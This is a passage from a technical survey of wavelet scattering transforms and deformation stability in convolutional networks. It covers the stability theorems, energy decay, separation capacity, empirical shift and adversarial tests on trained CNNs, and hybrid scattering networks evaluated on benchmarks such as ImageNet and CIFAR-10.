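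Getter and Trapasso describe Mallat's result as the only one of its kind that covers a scattering cascade of any depth. Many other stability results assume that the image is smooth, so a small warp barely changes it, and then rely on the network being nonexpansive. That reasoning applies to any nonexpansive map, so it reveals nothing about the architecture.

These guarantees alone do not make a representation useful. As Czaja and colleagues note, the single number $\|x\|$ also preserves the norm, is unchanged by translations and changes little under small warps, yet it contains almost no information about what is in an image. The case for scattering also rests on the detail that its higher orders retain and on its accuracy in classifying handwritten digits and textures.

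### What the proofs assume about the wavelets

The theorems need different things from the filters.

| Result | Assumptions about the filters |
| --- | --- |
| Nonexpansiveness | The squared responses add up to at most 1 at every frequency |
| Energy conservation | They add up to exactly 1, and the averaging filter doesn't vanish at frequency zero |
| Limit of translation invariance | They add up to at most 1, and the averaging filter's band shrinks to zero as the window grows |
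| Deformation bound | They add up to exactly 1; the wavelet and the window are twice differentiable and, with their derivatives, decay at least as fast as $\lvert u\rvert^{-(d+2)}$ in $d$ dimensions |

Mallat states the deformation bound for admissible wavelets, but the argument for a fixed number of layers appears to use only the properties in the table. Waldspurger's theorem on fast energy decay also requires wavelets that respond more strongly to positive than to negative frequencies, which excludes real wavelets. With real wavelets, the energy may not move towards low frequencies in the same way, but Getter's theorem shows that it still vanishes eventually.

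The wavelets used in practice don't meet every assumption. In all their classification experiments, Bruna and Mallat used Morlet wavelets, which are complex waves under a Gaussian window with a small correction that makes them average to zero. Their squared responses add up to between 0.75 and 1, depending on the frequency. The transform is therefore nonexpansive, but each layer can lose up to a quarter of the energy at some frequencies, so energy isn't exactly conserved. (The Caltech-101 percentages come from cubic spline wavelets, which satisfy the condition for conserving energy exactly.) The theorems also concern functions on a continuous plane, whereas the 32×32 example keeps one sample every 8 pixels. This subsampling breaks exact covariance, as it does in a trained CNN, though the averaging window limits the error by smoothing the signal first.

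## Stability theorems for general convolutional networks, and tests on trained ones

Mallat's theorems concern wavelets and the modulus, whereas trained networks learn their filters and mostly use rectifiers. Wiatowski and Bölcskei (2015), in *A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction*, extended the theory to most of the components used in practice, with max pooling the main exception. Their networks keep the tree structure of the scattering transform. The filters can be wavelets, curvelets, random filters or learned ones. The nonlinearity can be a rectifier, a hyperbolic tangent or a modulus, and pooling by subsampling or averaging may follow it. The filters, nonlinearity and pooling can all differ from one layer to the next.

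### The admissibility condition

A map is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if it never multiplies the distance between two inputs by more than $L$. It is nonexpansive if this holds with a constant of at most 1.

Three numbers describe layer $n$. The number $B_n$ limits the strength of the filters,

$$\|x\star\chi\|^2+\sum_g\|x\star g\|^2\le B_n\|x\|^2,$$

where the filters $g$ feed the next layer and $\chi$ produces an output, as the averaging window does in a scattering transform. $L_n$ is the Lipschitz constant of the nonlinearity, and $R_n$ is that of any averaging in the pooling step. The network is admissible if every layer satisfies

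$$\max\{B_n,\;B_nL_n^2R_n^2\}\le 1.$$

Mallat's transform meets the condition because all three numbers equal 1. A rectifier also has a Lipschitz constant of 1 on real signals. If a nonlinearity can double distances, halving the strength of the filters compensates, since $B_n$ depends on the square of that strength. The condition rules out very little, because any filters with a finite $B_n$ can be rescaled to meet it.

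It also sets no lower limit on the filters. Wiatowski and Bölcskei note that their two main theorems still hold when the filters miss some frequencies entirely, although the features may then lack something essential. Both theorems hold even for a network whose filters are all zero, which gives every image the same output.

### Translation invariance through pooling

In this theory, pooling by a factor $s_n$ shrinks the signal. It replaces $x(u)$ with $s_n^{d/2}x(s_nu)$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and the prefactor preserves the energy. A shift by $t$ before this step becomes a shift by $t/s_n$ after it. The filters and pointwise nonlinearities commute with translation, so the features $\Phi_n$ after $n$ layers satisfy

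$$\Phi_n(L_tx)=L_{t/(s_1\cdots s_n)}\Phi_n(x).$$

If each of five layers pools by a factor of 2, a shift of 4 pixels in the image moves the final features by only an eighth of a pixel. Such a small shift hardly changes them if the output filter is smooth. More precisely, if $|\hat\chi(\omega)|\,|\omega|\le K$ at every frequency and in every layer, then

$$\|\Phi_n(L_tx)-\Phi_n(x)\|\le\frac{2\pi K|t|}{s_1\cdots s_n}\,\|x\|.$$

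With $K=0.1$, the bound for the 4-pixel shift is 126% of the image's norm after one layer and 8% after five.

Wiatowski and Bölcskei call this vertical invariance because it grows with depth. Mallat's invariance is horizontal. It comes from widening the averaging window and applies to every layer at once. Without pooling, the features remain fully covariant however deep the network is. Covariance suits tasks such as locating the corner of an eye in a photograph, for which layers close to the input are more useful.

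The theorem treats signals as continuous functions, which removes a problem that real networks have. Keeping every $s$-th sample of a digital signal gives a new signal $h$ with the Fourier transform

$$\hat h(\theta)=\frac1s\sum_{k=0}^{s-1}\hat x\Big(\frac{\theta-k}{s}\Big).$$

The $k=0$ term is a stretched version of the original transform, and the continuous model of pooling keeps only this term. The other terms are the aliasing that breaks covariance in digital networks. The theorem therefore describes a network that pools without aliasing.

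### A deformation bound for every nonexpansive map

The deformation theorem covers band-limited signals, meaning those with no frequency above some limit $W$. If no entry of the warp's gradient exceeds $1/(2d)$, every admissible network satisfies

$$\|\Phi(L_\tau x)-\Phi(x)\|\le C\,W\sup|\tau|\,\|x\|,$$

with a constant $C$ that does not depend on the network.

The proof begins by showing that the network is nonexpansive. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, let $D_n$ be the total squared distance between the signals that enter layer $n$, so that $D_0=\|x-x'\|^2$. Convolution is linear, so the filters act directly on the differences between these signals, and $B_n\le1$ means that they cannot increase $D_n$. The output filter takes a share $E_n$, which is the squared distance between the layer's two outputs. By the admissibility condition, the nonlinearity and the pooling cannot enlarge the rest beyond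 what remains, which gives

$$E_n+D_{n+1}\le D_n.$$

Adding these inequalities over all layers cancels the intermediate distances and leaves $\sum_n E_n\le D_0$. The left-hand side is the squared distance between the two complete sets of features.

The rest of the proof involves only the image. A wave of frequency $W$ and amplitude 1 has a slope of at most $2\pi W$, so shifting it by $\tau$ changes its value at any point by at most $2\pi W|\tau|$. Wiatowski and Bölcskei prove a similar estimate for all band-limited signals, $\|L_\tau x-x\|\le C\,W\sup|\tau|\,\|x\|$. Setting $x'=L_\tau x$ in the first step gives the theorem.

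This argument uses only one property of the network, that it is nonexpansive. The same bound, with the same constant, therefore holds for the identity map, which leaves the pixels as they are, and for the map that sends every image to zero. The bound gives no reason to prefer wavelets to random filters, or a deep network to no network. The tolerance of warps that it guarantees comes from the smoothness of the images. Wiatowski and Bölcskei nevertheless regard the bound's generality as a strength, because the guarantee holds whatever the filters are.

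The bound is also weak for realistic images. For a pure shift, the constant $2\pi$ is enough, and two images of norm $\|x\|$ are never more than $2\|x\|$ apart. If an image has detail at up to 0.25 cycles per pixel, half the finest that a pixel grid can represent, the bound exceeds this limit for any shift of more than 1.3 pixels. Wiatowski and Bölcskei acknowledge that it becomes void at large bandwidths. For images with sharp edges, they cite a version that replaces $W\sup|\tau|$ with a power of the displacement. If an edge between black and white crosses a unit square and moves by 0.01, a hundredth of the area changes and the norm of the difference is 0.1. To halve that difference, the displacement must be a quarter as large.

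### Stability that comes from the architecture

Nicola and Trapasso call stability structural when it comes from the design of the transform rather than the smoothness of the images. Mallat's bound is structural because it does not depend on the bandwidth of the image.

Their weaker smoothness requirement for the warp is that $|\nabla\tau(u)-\nabla\tau(v)|\le c\,|u-v|^\alpha$ for some $\alpha>0$. They demonstrated instability with rapid jitters, which they made by squeezing one smooth signal and one smooth warp by a factor of $2^n$. At $n=10$, the displacement is about a thousandth of its original size, while the signal's frequencies are about a thousand times higher. The product $W\sup|\tau|$ stays roughly the same, so Wiatowski and Bölcskei's bound also allows the coefficients to change by a fixed amount.

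For band-limited signals, Nicola and Trapasso came close to a bound that uses only the displacement, the gradient and the norm, even for warps whose gradient jumps from place to place. Their bound, which they can fully justify in one dimension with suitable wavelets, has a gradient term that grows no faster than $W^\varepsilon$ in the bandwidth $W$, for any chosen $\varepsilon>0$, with a constant that depends on $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, a thousandfold increase in bandwidth roughly doubles this term but multiplies the bound for general networks by a thousand, so wavelets have a provable advantage that the general theorem does not capture.

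Mallat's theorem guarantees structural stability for an infinitely deep network only if the norms of the signals entering all the layers have a finite sum. Wiatowski and Bölcskei thought this would be hard to verify. *Energy Propagation in Scattering Convolution Networks Can Be Arbitrarily Slow* later proved that the sum is infinite for a dense set of signals, so there are exceptions to the guarantee arbitrarily close to any image. Building such a signal involves adding infinitely many components at widely separated frequencies. A pixel grid can't represent arbitrarily high frequencies, so these exceptions probably matter little for digital images. The version of the theorem for a fixed number of layers doesn't need the sum to be finite.

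### Energy decay in general networks

The number of layers worth computing depends on how much energy remains for the next one. Wiatowski, Grohs and Bölcskei studied this remaining energy in *Energy Propagation in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), for networks that use the modulus without pooling, again allowing different filters in each layer. In two dimensions, they required each filter to respond only to frequencies in one (possibly rotated) quadrant of the frequency plane, and not to those near zero.

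Under these conditions, the energy remaining after $N$ layers falls at least as fast as a power of $N$. For images with sharp edges, the guaranteed exponent is only about 0.2, so halving the bound on the remaining energy takes roughly 28 times as many layers. The guarantees are much stronger in one dimension, where the remaining energy of a band-limited signal falls by a factor of at least 5/3 per layer for a broad family of wavelets and at least 3/2 for filters of fixed bandwidth. With the wavelets, 8 layers are enough to capture 95% of the signal's energy. Bruna and Mallat's measurements on photographs suggest that the remaining energy falls faster for real images than the theorems guarantee.

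Pooling by a factor $s$ slows the guaranteed decay from a factor of 5/3 per layer to $5/(3s)$, which is about 1.11 for $s=1.5$. The usual pooling factor of 2 is larger than 5/3, so the guarantee fails for these wavelets, although other wavelets can give faster decay.

Energy conservation also ensures that only the zero image has features that are all zero. If a nonzero image had all-zero features, a linear classifier without a bias term would give it a score of zero whatever the weights, and so could not classify it. Filters that cover every frequency in every layer do not guarantee on their own that nonzero images have nonzero features.

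The proof relies on the modulus moving energy to low frequencies. Rectifiers, sigmoids and hyperbolic tangents do not do this in the same way, and Wiatowski and colleagues left open whether energy decays or is conserved with them. Their results therefore do not apply to ordinary trained networks.

### Counting what a network can tell apart

The all-zero network is perfectly stable but useless, because it can't tell inputs apart. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) studies this ability in scattering networks. There are $2^N$ ways to assign $N$ inputs to two classes. A network can separate a given assignment if some hyperplane through the origin of its feature space has one class on each side. Its separation capacity is the largest $N$ for which it can separate at least half of the assignments, for almost every choice of $N$ inputs.

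The definition builds on a formula by the information theorist Thomas Cover. If a network has $m$ features and no unusual linear relations hold between the points, the number of separable assignments is

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

With two features and four points, this gives 8 of the 16 assignments, exactly half. With five points it gives only 10 of 32, so the capacity is 4. In general, the capacity is $2m$.

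Häberle and Bölcskei prove that the capacity is twice the number of dimensions that the features span, taking the smallest such number over all sets of inputs with positive volume. Features that are linear combinations of other features therefore don't increase the capacity. The all-zero network has a capacity of 0, and the single number $\|x\|$, which is stable but nearly uninformative, has a capacity of 2. Unlike the deformation bound, the capacity depends on the choice of filters and nonlinearity.

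Häberle and Bölcskei work out an example with complex signals on a circle of $M$ positions. The filters divide the frequencies into equal, non-overlapping bands, and the nonlinearity is the squared modulus. For $M = 25$ and five bands of five frequencies, their formulas give a capacity of 60 with one layer and 84 with two or more. The raw signal consists of 50 real numbers and has a capacity of 100, so a linear classifier can separate fewer assignments with this network's features than with the raw signal.

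Depth adds so little because the modulus is squared. The squared modulus of a five-frequency band contains only nine frequencies, centred on zero. The output filter captures five of these, and the two neighbouring bands receive two each. Squaring again leaves only three low frequencies, and the output filter captures them all, so nothing reaches the third layer.

With the plain modulus, the envelopes of each band span all 25 dimensions, compared with 9 for the squared modulus. The four bands that feed the next layer together span 100 dimensions before averaging, instead of 36. Häberle and Bölcskei prove this for a wide class of non-polynomial nonlinearities, as long as the filter's frequencies do not all fall in a smaller repeating pattern. Any filter with two adjacent frequencies meets this condition.

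Pooling usually lowers the capacity. On a circle of 25 positions, keeping every fifth sample only ever returns the same five values. Keeping every second sample loses nothing, because two trips around the circle visit all 25 positions. An average that blocks some frequencies also lowers the capacity. Vertical invariance requires pooling, so it usually reduces the number of assignments a network can separate.

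A network with high capacity is not necessarily a good classifier. Capacity gives equal weight to every assignment of labels, including arbitrary ones that no real task involves, and a network that can fit arbitrary labels may generalise badly. Capacity also counts faint features as fully as strong ones, so a third scattering layer would contribute as much per dimension as the first, however little energy reaches it.

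### Amplification in trained layers

The main tests of these ideas on trained networks date from 2013 to 2021, when CNNs were the leading designs in computer vision. These tests are useful for judging the theorems but don't describe current models.

Unlike the layers in the theory, a trained layer sums its filters' outputs over all incoming channels and adds biases. At each frequency, a matrix maps the incoming channels to the outgoing ones, and the natural counterpart of $B_n$ is the square of the largest amplification by any of these matrices. Ordinary training does nothing to keep this below 1. For example, the 3×3 edge filter with −1 down its left column and 1 down its right amplifies vertical stripes that repeat every four pixels by a factor of 6, so any layer containing it has a $B_n$ of at least 36.

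In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues calculated upper limits on how much each layer of AlexNet can amplify a difference between two inputs. The limits ranged from 2.75 to 11 for the five convolutional layers and from about 3 to 4 for the three final layers. Their product, about 800,000, is an upper limit for the whole network. The network could reach it only if each layer passed on the difference that the next layer amplifies most, so the true maximum is probably much smaller.

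Rescaling can make such a network nonexpansive without changing any of its answers. A rectifier satisfies $\rho(a/c)=\rho(a)/c$ for positive $c$, so dividing the filters and biases by suitable constants only scales down the class scores. If a network multiplies distances by at most $A$ and the highest score exceeds the second highest by $m$, then changing the answer requires an image change of norm at least $m/(\sqrt2A)$. Rescaling divides $m$ and $A$ by the same factor, so it does not improve this bound. With $m=10$ and $A=800{,}000$, the bound guarantees only that image changes of norm less than about 0.000009 cannot change the answer.

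Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples, in which changes too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify an image. If a change of norm $\varepsilon$ alters the answer, then $A$ must be at least $m/(\sqrt2\varepsilon)$. Trained networks therefore amplify some differences strongly relative to the gaps between their scores, and admissibility gives little protection against such changes. Adversarial changes are usually added to the image rather than made by warping it, so these results concern resistance to noise more than stability to deformation.

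### Shifts of one pixel

Azulay and Weiss fixed their one-pixel changes in advance, rather than searching for harmful ones, and tried them on six trained CNNs. In the first test they shifted the crop taken from each photograph, and in the second they shifted a shrunken copy of the photograph on a black background. In the third they filled the background with colours extrapolated from the photograph, and in the fourth they enlarged the shrunken photograph by one pixel instead of moving it. The table gives the percentage of images whose top label changed in the first two tests. The trained networks came from the software packages Keras and PyTorch.

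| Network | Crop shifted by one pixel | Photograph shifted on black |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16, Keras | 5 | 11 |
| ResNet50, Keras | 14 | 29 |
| VGG16, PyTorch | 6.2 | 18 |
| ResNet50, PyTorch | 6.1 | 20 |
| DenseNet121, PyTorch | 6.8 | 19 |

The two versions of ResNet50 nominally have the same architecture, but the top label changes more than twice as often for crops in one as in the other, so the difference must come from training or small differences in implementation. In the Keras version, the probability of the original top label moved by an average of 5.8 percentage points for crops and 9.3 for the black background, so near-ties between labels do not explain the changes.

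Azulay and Weiss also measured the effect of depth by training a separate classifier on the output of each of many intermediate layers. A one-pixel shift changed the classifier's answer less than 5% of the time in early layers and more often in deeper ones. The vertical invariance theorem predicts that shifts matter less with depth. The mismatch is likely due to aliasing, which the theorem leaves out.

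Subsampling does more damage when filters respond more sharply. If a filter responds only when part of an object is exactly at its centre, subsampling can skip that position and lose the response, whereas a broader response still appears in the retained samples. For InceptionResNetV2, Azulay and Weiss put the total subsampling factor at 60, so exact invariance holds for only one shift in 3,600. Smooth warps cause the same problem because they move each small part of an image almost as a translation would.

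In their example images, the last layer of VGG16 had broad, blurred responses whose sum stayed roughly constant when the image shifted, while newer networks had sharper responses whose sum changed. The failure rates only partly support this contrast. VGG16 was much steadier than ResNet50 in the Keras versions, but the two were about equal in PyTorch.

### Pooling, training and relative stability

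Designers originally included pooling to make networks tolerate small warps. *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs* (Ruderman, 2018) tested whether pooling does this in networks for natural images. Networks without pooling layers between their convolutions could reach a suitable degree of stability, and adding these layers did not guarantee it. Pooling made untrained networks more stable than was best for classification, and training had to counteract this.

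Training adjusted deformation stability largely by changing how smooth the filters were. This fits Azulay and Weiss's explanation, because a smooth filter gives a broad response that varies little when a feature moves slightly. The appropriate amount of stability also differed between tasks and between layers. Ruderman's results are therefore evidence against the views that the architecture fixes deformation stability and that more stability is always better.

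In 2021 Leonardo Petrini and colleagues found a measure of stability that does track accuracy. They generated random smooth warps of a controlled size and compared their effect on a network's output $f$ with the effect of random noise $\eta$ of the same norm as the change that the warp makes to the image:

$$R_f=\frac{\mathbb E\,\|f(L_\tau x)-f(x)\|^2}{\mathbb E\,\|f(x+\eta)-f(x)\|^2}.$$

A value of 1 means that the network is as sensitive to warps as to noise. This ratio was strongly related to test error, while stability to warps alone was not. For 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the test error was approximately $0.2\sqrt{R_f}$, which is 2% for $R_f=0.01$ and about 6% for $R_f=0.1$. This correlation does not prove that lowering the ratio would reduce the error, since something else about the better networks could improve both.

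Before training, the ratio was around 1, and in the best architectures training reduced it by several orders of magnitude. This is compatible with Ruderman's finding that pooling makes untrained networks very stable, because a network that responds weakly to every small change is stable to warps, but no more so than to noise. The extra stability to warps that accompanies accuracy appears during training. A bound that uses only the nonexpansive property cannot explain it, because such a bound sets the same limit for a warp and for noise whenever they change the image by the same amount.

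## What learning adds to fixed wavelet filters

Classification accuracy gives a rough measure of how much a theory of fixed filters leaves out. If images of the same class differed only by translations, small warps and random texture, a simple classifier on scattering coefficients should do as well as a trained network. Lower accuracy suggests variation that the wavelets were not designed to handle, although the choice of classifier and the amount of tuning also affect accuracy.

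### From digits to photographs

In 2012, Bruna and Mallat tested two classifiers on the scattering coefficients of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The first classifier averages the coefficients of each digit's training images and finds the directions in which they vary most. It assigns a new image to the digit whose average is nearest, ignoring differences along that digit's directions. The second is a support vector machine (SVM) with a Gaussian kernel, which fits a curved boundary between classes. The table compares their error rates, in percent, with those of a convolutional network that learned all its filters.

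| Training images | Scattering, class averages | Scattering, SVM | Convolutional network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 4.7 | 5.6 | 7.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.21 |
| 5,000 | 1.03 | 1.4 | 1.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.88 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 60,000 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

With the full training set, the SVM made 43 mistakes and the network made 53, a difference too small to rank them. With 300 training images, the classifier based on class averages made about a third fewer errors than the network. On randomly rotated digits, with 12,000 training images, scattering had an error rate of 4.4%, compared with 8.8% for a convolutional network.

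Bruna and Mallat tested texture classification on CUReT, which contains photographs of 61 materials under varying light and viewing angles. With 46 training images per material, scattering and class averages gave an error of 0.2%. The best earlier results they cite are 1.53% and 2.46%, both from methods that predate deep learning. They didn't test a learned network, so this result doesn't show how much learning would add.

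Photographs of objects are harder to classify. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, and CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in a hundred classes. Caltech-101 and Caltech-256 have larger images but only 30 training examples per class. For these datasets, *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification* (Oyallon and Mallat, 2014) added wavelets along rotations. Rotating an image moves each feature to a new position and shifts its response from one wavelet direction to another, so the second layer filters along the angle as well as across the image. This captures how responses vary with direction, as they do at a corner, and the classifier can then learn how much rotation invariance to use. The angular wavelets raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.5 on Caltech-101, where the images are larger and a rotation moves the pixels further.

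ImageNet is the hardest test, with 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. In *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (2019), Zarka, Thiry and colleagues fed the images' scattering coefficients to a small network with two hidden layers, the same kind of classifier that AlexNet uses. The next table gives the accuracies in percent.

| Dataset and year | Classifier on scattering coefficients | Accuracy | Learned network | Accuracy |
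| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 2012 | Gaussian SVM | 99.57 | CNN | 99.47 |
| CIFAR-10, 2014 | Gaussian SVM | 82.3 | CNN | 91.8 |
| CIFAR-100, 2014 | Gaussian SVM | 56.8 | CNN | 65.4 |
| Caltech-101, 2014 | Gaussian SVM | 79.9 | CNN pretrained on ImageNet | 91.4 |
| Caltech-256, 2014 | Gaussian SVM | 43.6 | CNN pretrained on ImageNet | 70.6 |
| ImageNet, 2019 | Two hidden layers | 42.0 | AlexNet | 56.5 |

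The ImageNet row understates the gap, because AlexNet was seven years old by 2019. Scattering also owed much of its accuracy to the classifier. It reached only 26.1% with a linear classifier, which should have been enough if the wavelets had already linearised the variation within each class.

The difference between trained networks and fixed wavelet filters probably does not come mainly from the first layers. *Generic Deep Networks with Wavelet Scattering* (2013) found that two fixed scattering layers were about as accurate on the Caltech datasets as two layers of a network pretrained on ImageNet.

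### Why the gap widens

Most of the variation among handwritten 3s comes from shifts and bends of a single template. Scattering coefficients respond almost linearly to small warps, so the 3s should lie close to a flat surface of fairly low dimension. Using 40,000 training digits, Bruna and Mallat found that 140-dimensional surfaces captured all but 2% of the energy within each class, and that the squared distance to the nearest wrong class's surface was four times that to the right one. Textures are also easy to classify, because two samples of the same material have nearly equal coefficients when averaged over a large window.

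Neither argument applies to chairs. No small warp turns an armchair into a stool, so the deformation bound gives no reason to expect their coefficients to be close. Chairs also appear against different backgrounds, and local averaging mixes a chair's edges with those of the background. Zarka and colleagues attribute the gap on complex images to these two kinds of variation, in the structure of patterns and in clutter. Removing this variation without merging classes requires information about which patterns matter for the label, which fixed wavelets don't contain.

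Scattering probably kept most of the information needed to classify photographs, but in a form that simple classifiers could not use. Mallat tested how much information scattering keeps by reconstructing images from their coefficients. When the averaging window covered the whole image, textures came out well, but some photographs lost patterns that classification needs. With a smaller window and as many coefficients as pixels, the reconstructions were good. The classification experiments on photographs used such smaller windows.

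### Learning only the later layers

*Scaling the Scattering Transform* (Oyallon, Belilovsky and Zagoruyko, 2017) tested on ImageNet whether a learned network can start from scattering coefficients and lose little accuracy. Its scattering transform uses fixed wavelets to turn each photograph into a 28×28 grid with 651 channels, and a ten-layer residual network (ResNet) is trained on the result. This hybrid reached 68.7% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for an ordinary ResNet with 18 learned layers. The hybrid had fewer learned layers but slightly more weights, 12.8 million compared with 11.7 million.

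The match with ResNet-18 shows that fixed early layers don't necessarily reduce accuracy at that scale. But a ResNet with 200 layers reached 78.3%, and Oyallon and colleagues didn't build a hybrid of comparable size. On CIFAR-10, their best hybrid reached 93.1%, against 96.0% for a wide ResNet trained from the pixels. They had tuned the hybrid less and expected better training methods to help it. *Efficient Hybrid Network* (2022) still described a significant gap between hybrids and fully trained networks.

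A smaller version of the hybrid starts from a 14×14 grid in which each position describes a separate patch of about 16×16 pixels. Three learned layers then combine the channels at each position without mixing positions, and only the final fully connected layers combine information across patches. This design reached 57.0%, about the same as AlexNet's 56.9%. Most of AlexNet's gain over plain scattering can therefore come from describing small patches better, with no context from the rest of the image until the final layers.

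Oyallon and colleagues also examined how the weights of the first learned layer vary with wavelet direction. If the weights change slowly with angle, the layer adds up responses from neighbouring directions, and a small rotation barely affects the sum. Most of the energy in the weights was in these slow variations, so the layer had learned some invariance to local rotations. They wrote the weights as a sum of waves in angle and, without retraining, set 80% of the coefficients to zero. Accuracy fell by only about 2 points.

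### One learned dictionary

Three learned layers are still hard to analyse. Zarka and colleagues replaced them with an operation that has a precise definition, sparse coding. Let $\beta$ be the list of scattering coefficients at one position, which a learned linear map first reduces from 1,539 numbers to 256. A dictionary $D$ contains 2,048 learned patterns of the same length, and the sparse code describes $\beta$ with as few of them as it can:

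$$\alpha = \arg\min_{a\ge 0}\; \tfrac12\|Da-\beta\|^2+\lambda\sum_m a_m.$$

The penalty $\lambda$ sets how strongly a pattern must be present to appear in the code. If the patterns were all perpendicular, the solution would be $\rho(D^{T}\beta-\lambda)$. For instance, if $\beta$ matched three such patterns with strengths 5, 1 and 0.5 and $\lambda=2$, the code would be 3, 0, 0. This removes weak matches, which often come from clutter.

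The learned patterns overlap, so the code needs several steps. Each step computes

$$\alpha_n=\rho\big(\alpha_{n-1}+D^{T}(\beta-D\alpha_{n-1})-\lambda_n\big),$$

starting from zero. It finds the part of $\beta$ that the current code doesn't explain, matches that part against the dictionary, and subtracts a threshold that gets lower with every step. This is a network layer with a rectifier and a bias. Twelve such steps make a twelve-layer network in which every layer uses the same matrix. Training adjusts $D$, $\lambda$, the linear map and the classifier, while the wavelets stay fixed.

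| Input to the classifier | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Scattering coefficients | 42.0 |
| Reconstruction $D\alpha$ | 56.9 |
| Sparse code $\alpha$ | 59.2 |
| Code with a second learned matrix in place of $D^{T}$ | 62.8 |
| AlexNet's own features | 56.5 |

The reconstruction $D\alpha$ has only 256 channels, and by the data processing inequality it can't contain more information about the label than the scattering coefficients do. Accuracy still rises by about 15 points, so the gain must come from making the existing information easier to use. About 4% of the entries in the sparse code $\alpha$ are above zero, and the reconstruction differs from $\beta$ by about half of $\beta$'s norm. Zarka and colleagues interpret the discarded part as clutter, mostly variation within classes. The sparse code also raised a linear classifier's accuracy from 26.1% to 51.6%.

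The mathematics explains only part of this network. Zarka and colleagues prove that the steps converge quickly if the number of active patterns times the largest overlap between two patterns is below 1/2. In the trained network that product was about 60, so the proof does not apply, but the steps still converged, with a relative squared error of 0.02 after twelve steps. Learning a second matrix in place of $D^{T}$ raised accuracy by another 3.6 points, but the network no longer solved the sparse coding problem, so the theory doesn't explain the most accurate version. Even when the steps do compute a sparse code, the theory doesn't explain why training produced these 2,048 patterns.

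### Learning the wavelets themselves

*Parametric Scattering Networks* (2021) tested whether the problem was only a poor choice of wavelets. It let training adjust each wavelet's width, direction, frequency and aspect ratio. The wavelet formula, the modulus, the averaging and the two-layer cascade stay fixed. Two scales and eight directions give 16 wavelets with four numbers each, so there are only 64 numbers to learn. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, for different numbers of training images.

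| Model | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed wavelets, linear classifier | 36.0 | 48.1 | 53.3 | 65.6 |
| Learned wavelets, linear classifier | 37.8 | 52.7 | 57.4 | 69.6 |
| Fixed wavelets, wide ResNet | 43.2 | 61.7 | 68.2 | 92.3 |
| Learned wavelets, wide ResNet | 43.6 | 63.1 | 70.1 | 93.6 |
| Wide ResNet alone | 38.8 | 63.0 | 71.4 | 96.8 |

With the full training set, tuning the wavelets adds 4.0 points to a linear classifier's accuracy, while replacing that classifier with a wide ResNet adds more than 20. Most of the accuracy missing from fixed scattering therefore comes from the later layers. Much of the gain from tuning the wavelets doesn't require labels. Training them only to give similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image raised the linear classifier's accuracy to 68.5%.

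The learned wavelets became more selective about direction for CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, and less selective for textures. In every case they moved away from the standard design, in which the filters divide the energy of the image almost evenly across frequencies. Energy conservation therefore isn't necessary for good accuracy, although the standard wavelets were a better starting point than random ones when training images were scarce. The learned transform also remained about as stable as the fixed one when the X-rays were slightly rotated, sheared or rescaled, though these tests don't prove a new stability bound.

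Keeping the wavelet formula helps when training data are limited. With 1,000 training images, the hybrid's accuracy was 70.1% when its filters had to follow the formula and 57.6% when training could change every pixel of the filters. With 50,000 images, the difference was less than one percentage point.

### Few training images

Fixed filters leave less to learn, so they should help most when labels are scarce. On CIFAR-10, their advantage has disappeared with 500 or 1,000 training images but not with 100. In 2017, Oyallon and colleagues found that their hybrid beat a wide ResNet by 4.2 points with 100 images, 8.2 with 500 and 2.0 with 1,000. In the 2021 experiments, the fixed hybrid still led by 4.4 points with 100 images, but it trailed by 1.3 with 500 and 3.2 with 1,000. The later study applied a strong, ready-made set of random distortions to its training images. This is probably the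 main reason the ordinary network improved so much, since a network can learn from distorted copies some of the invariance that is built into scattering.

The advantage was larger for textures. KTH-TIPS2 contains photographs of 11 materials, and its standard test uses 1,188 images for training. Fixed scattering reached 66.2% with a linear classifier and 68.8% with a wide ResNet, while the wide ResNet alone reached 51.2%. With 1,000 chest X-rays for detecting COVID-19, the fixed hybrid reached 91.9% and the version with learned wavelets about 94%, compared with 88.8% for the wide ResNet and 90.9% for ResNet-50. The X-ray test set has only 400 images, so a difference of one percentage point is four images.

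*Parametric Scattering Networks* acknowledges that it didn't compare these models with pretrained networks, which are the usual choice for small datasets. In 2014, a network pretrained on ImageNet already beat scattering by 27 points on Caltech-256 with 30 training images per class. Pretrained models have become much stronger since then, including small ones like the CNNs that Siméoni and colleagues trained to imitate DINOv3. For photographs of everyday objects, scattering features are very unlikely to be competitive on accuracy in 2025 or 2026.

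Scattering is probably still most useful for textures and specialised images unlike anything in a pretraining set, especially with a few hundred labels or fewer. It can also reduce computation and memory use, because it shrinks the image before the learned layers. On 224×224-pixel images, the fixed hybrid trained on 58 images per second and used 2.9 gigabytes of memory, while the wide ResNet trained on 10 images per second and used 49.6 gigabytes. But the evidence for these uses is from 2021, and a comparison with current pretrained models could change this conclusion.

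### Symmetries that no one specified

None of these repairs explains what the learned layers compute in general. In 2016 Mallat proposed that the learned layers handle other kinds of variation the way wavelets handle translations and warps.

A symmetry of a classification task is a transformation that leaves the class unchanged. Small translations are symmetries of nearly every image task, and small rotations are symmetries of many. If a layer has eight filters, each rotated by 22.5 degrees from the one before, then turning the image by 22.5 degrees moves every response to the next channel and to a new position. A later layer that averages over neighbouring channels in effect pools over angle, as ordinary pooling does over position, so its output changes little when the image turns.

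Here someone chose rotation and designed the filters for it. Mallat's hypothesis is that training finds suitable filters for symmetries that no one has specified, such as the change from one style of chair to another. In symbols, a layer with weights $W_j$ satisfies

$$g\cdot\rho W_jx_{j-1}=\rho W_j(\bar g\cdot x_{j-1}),$$

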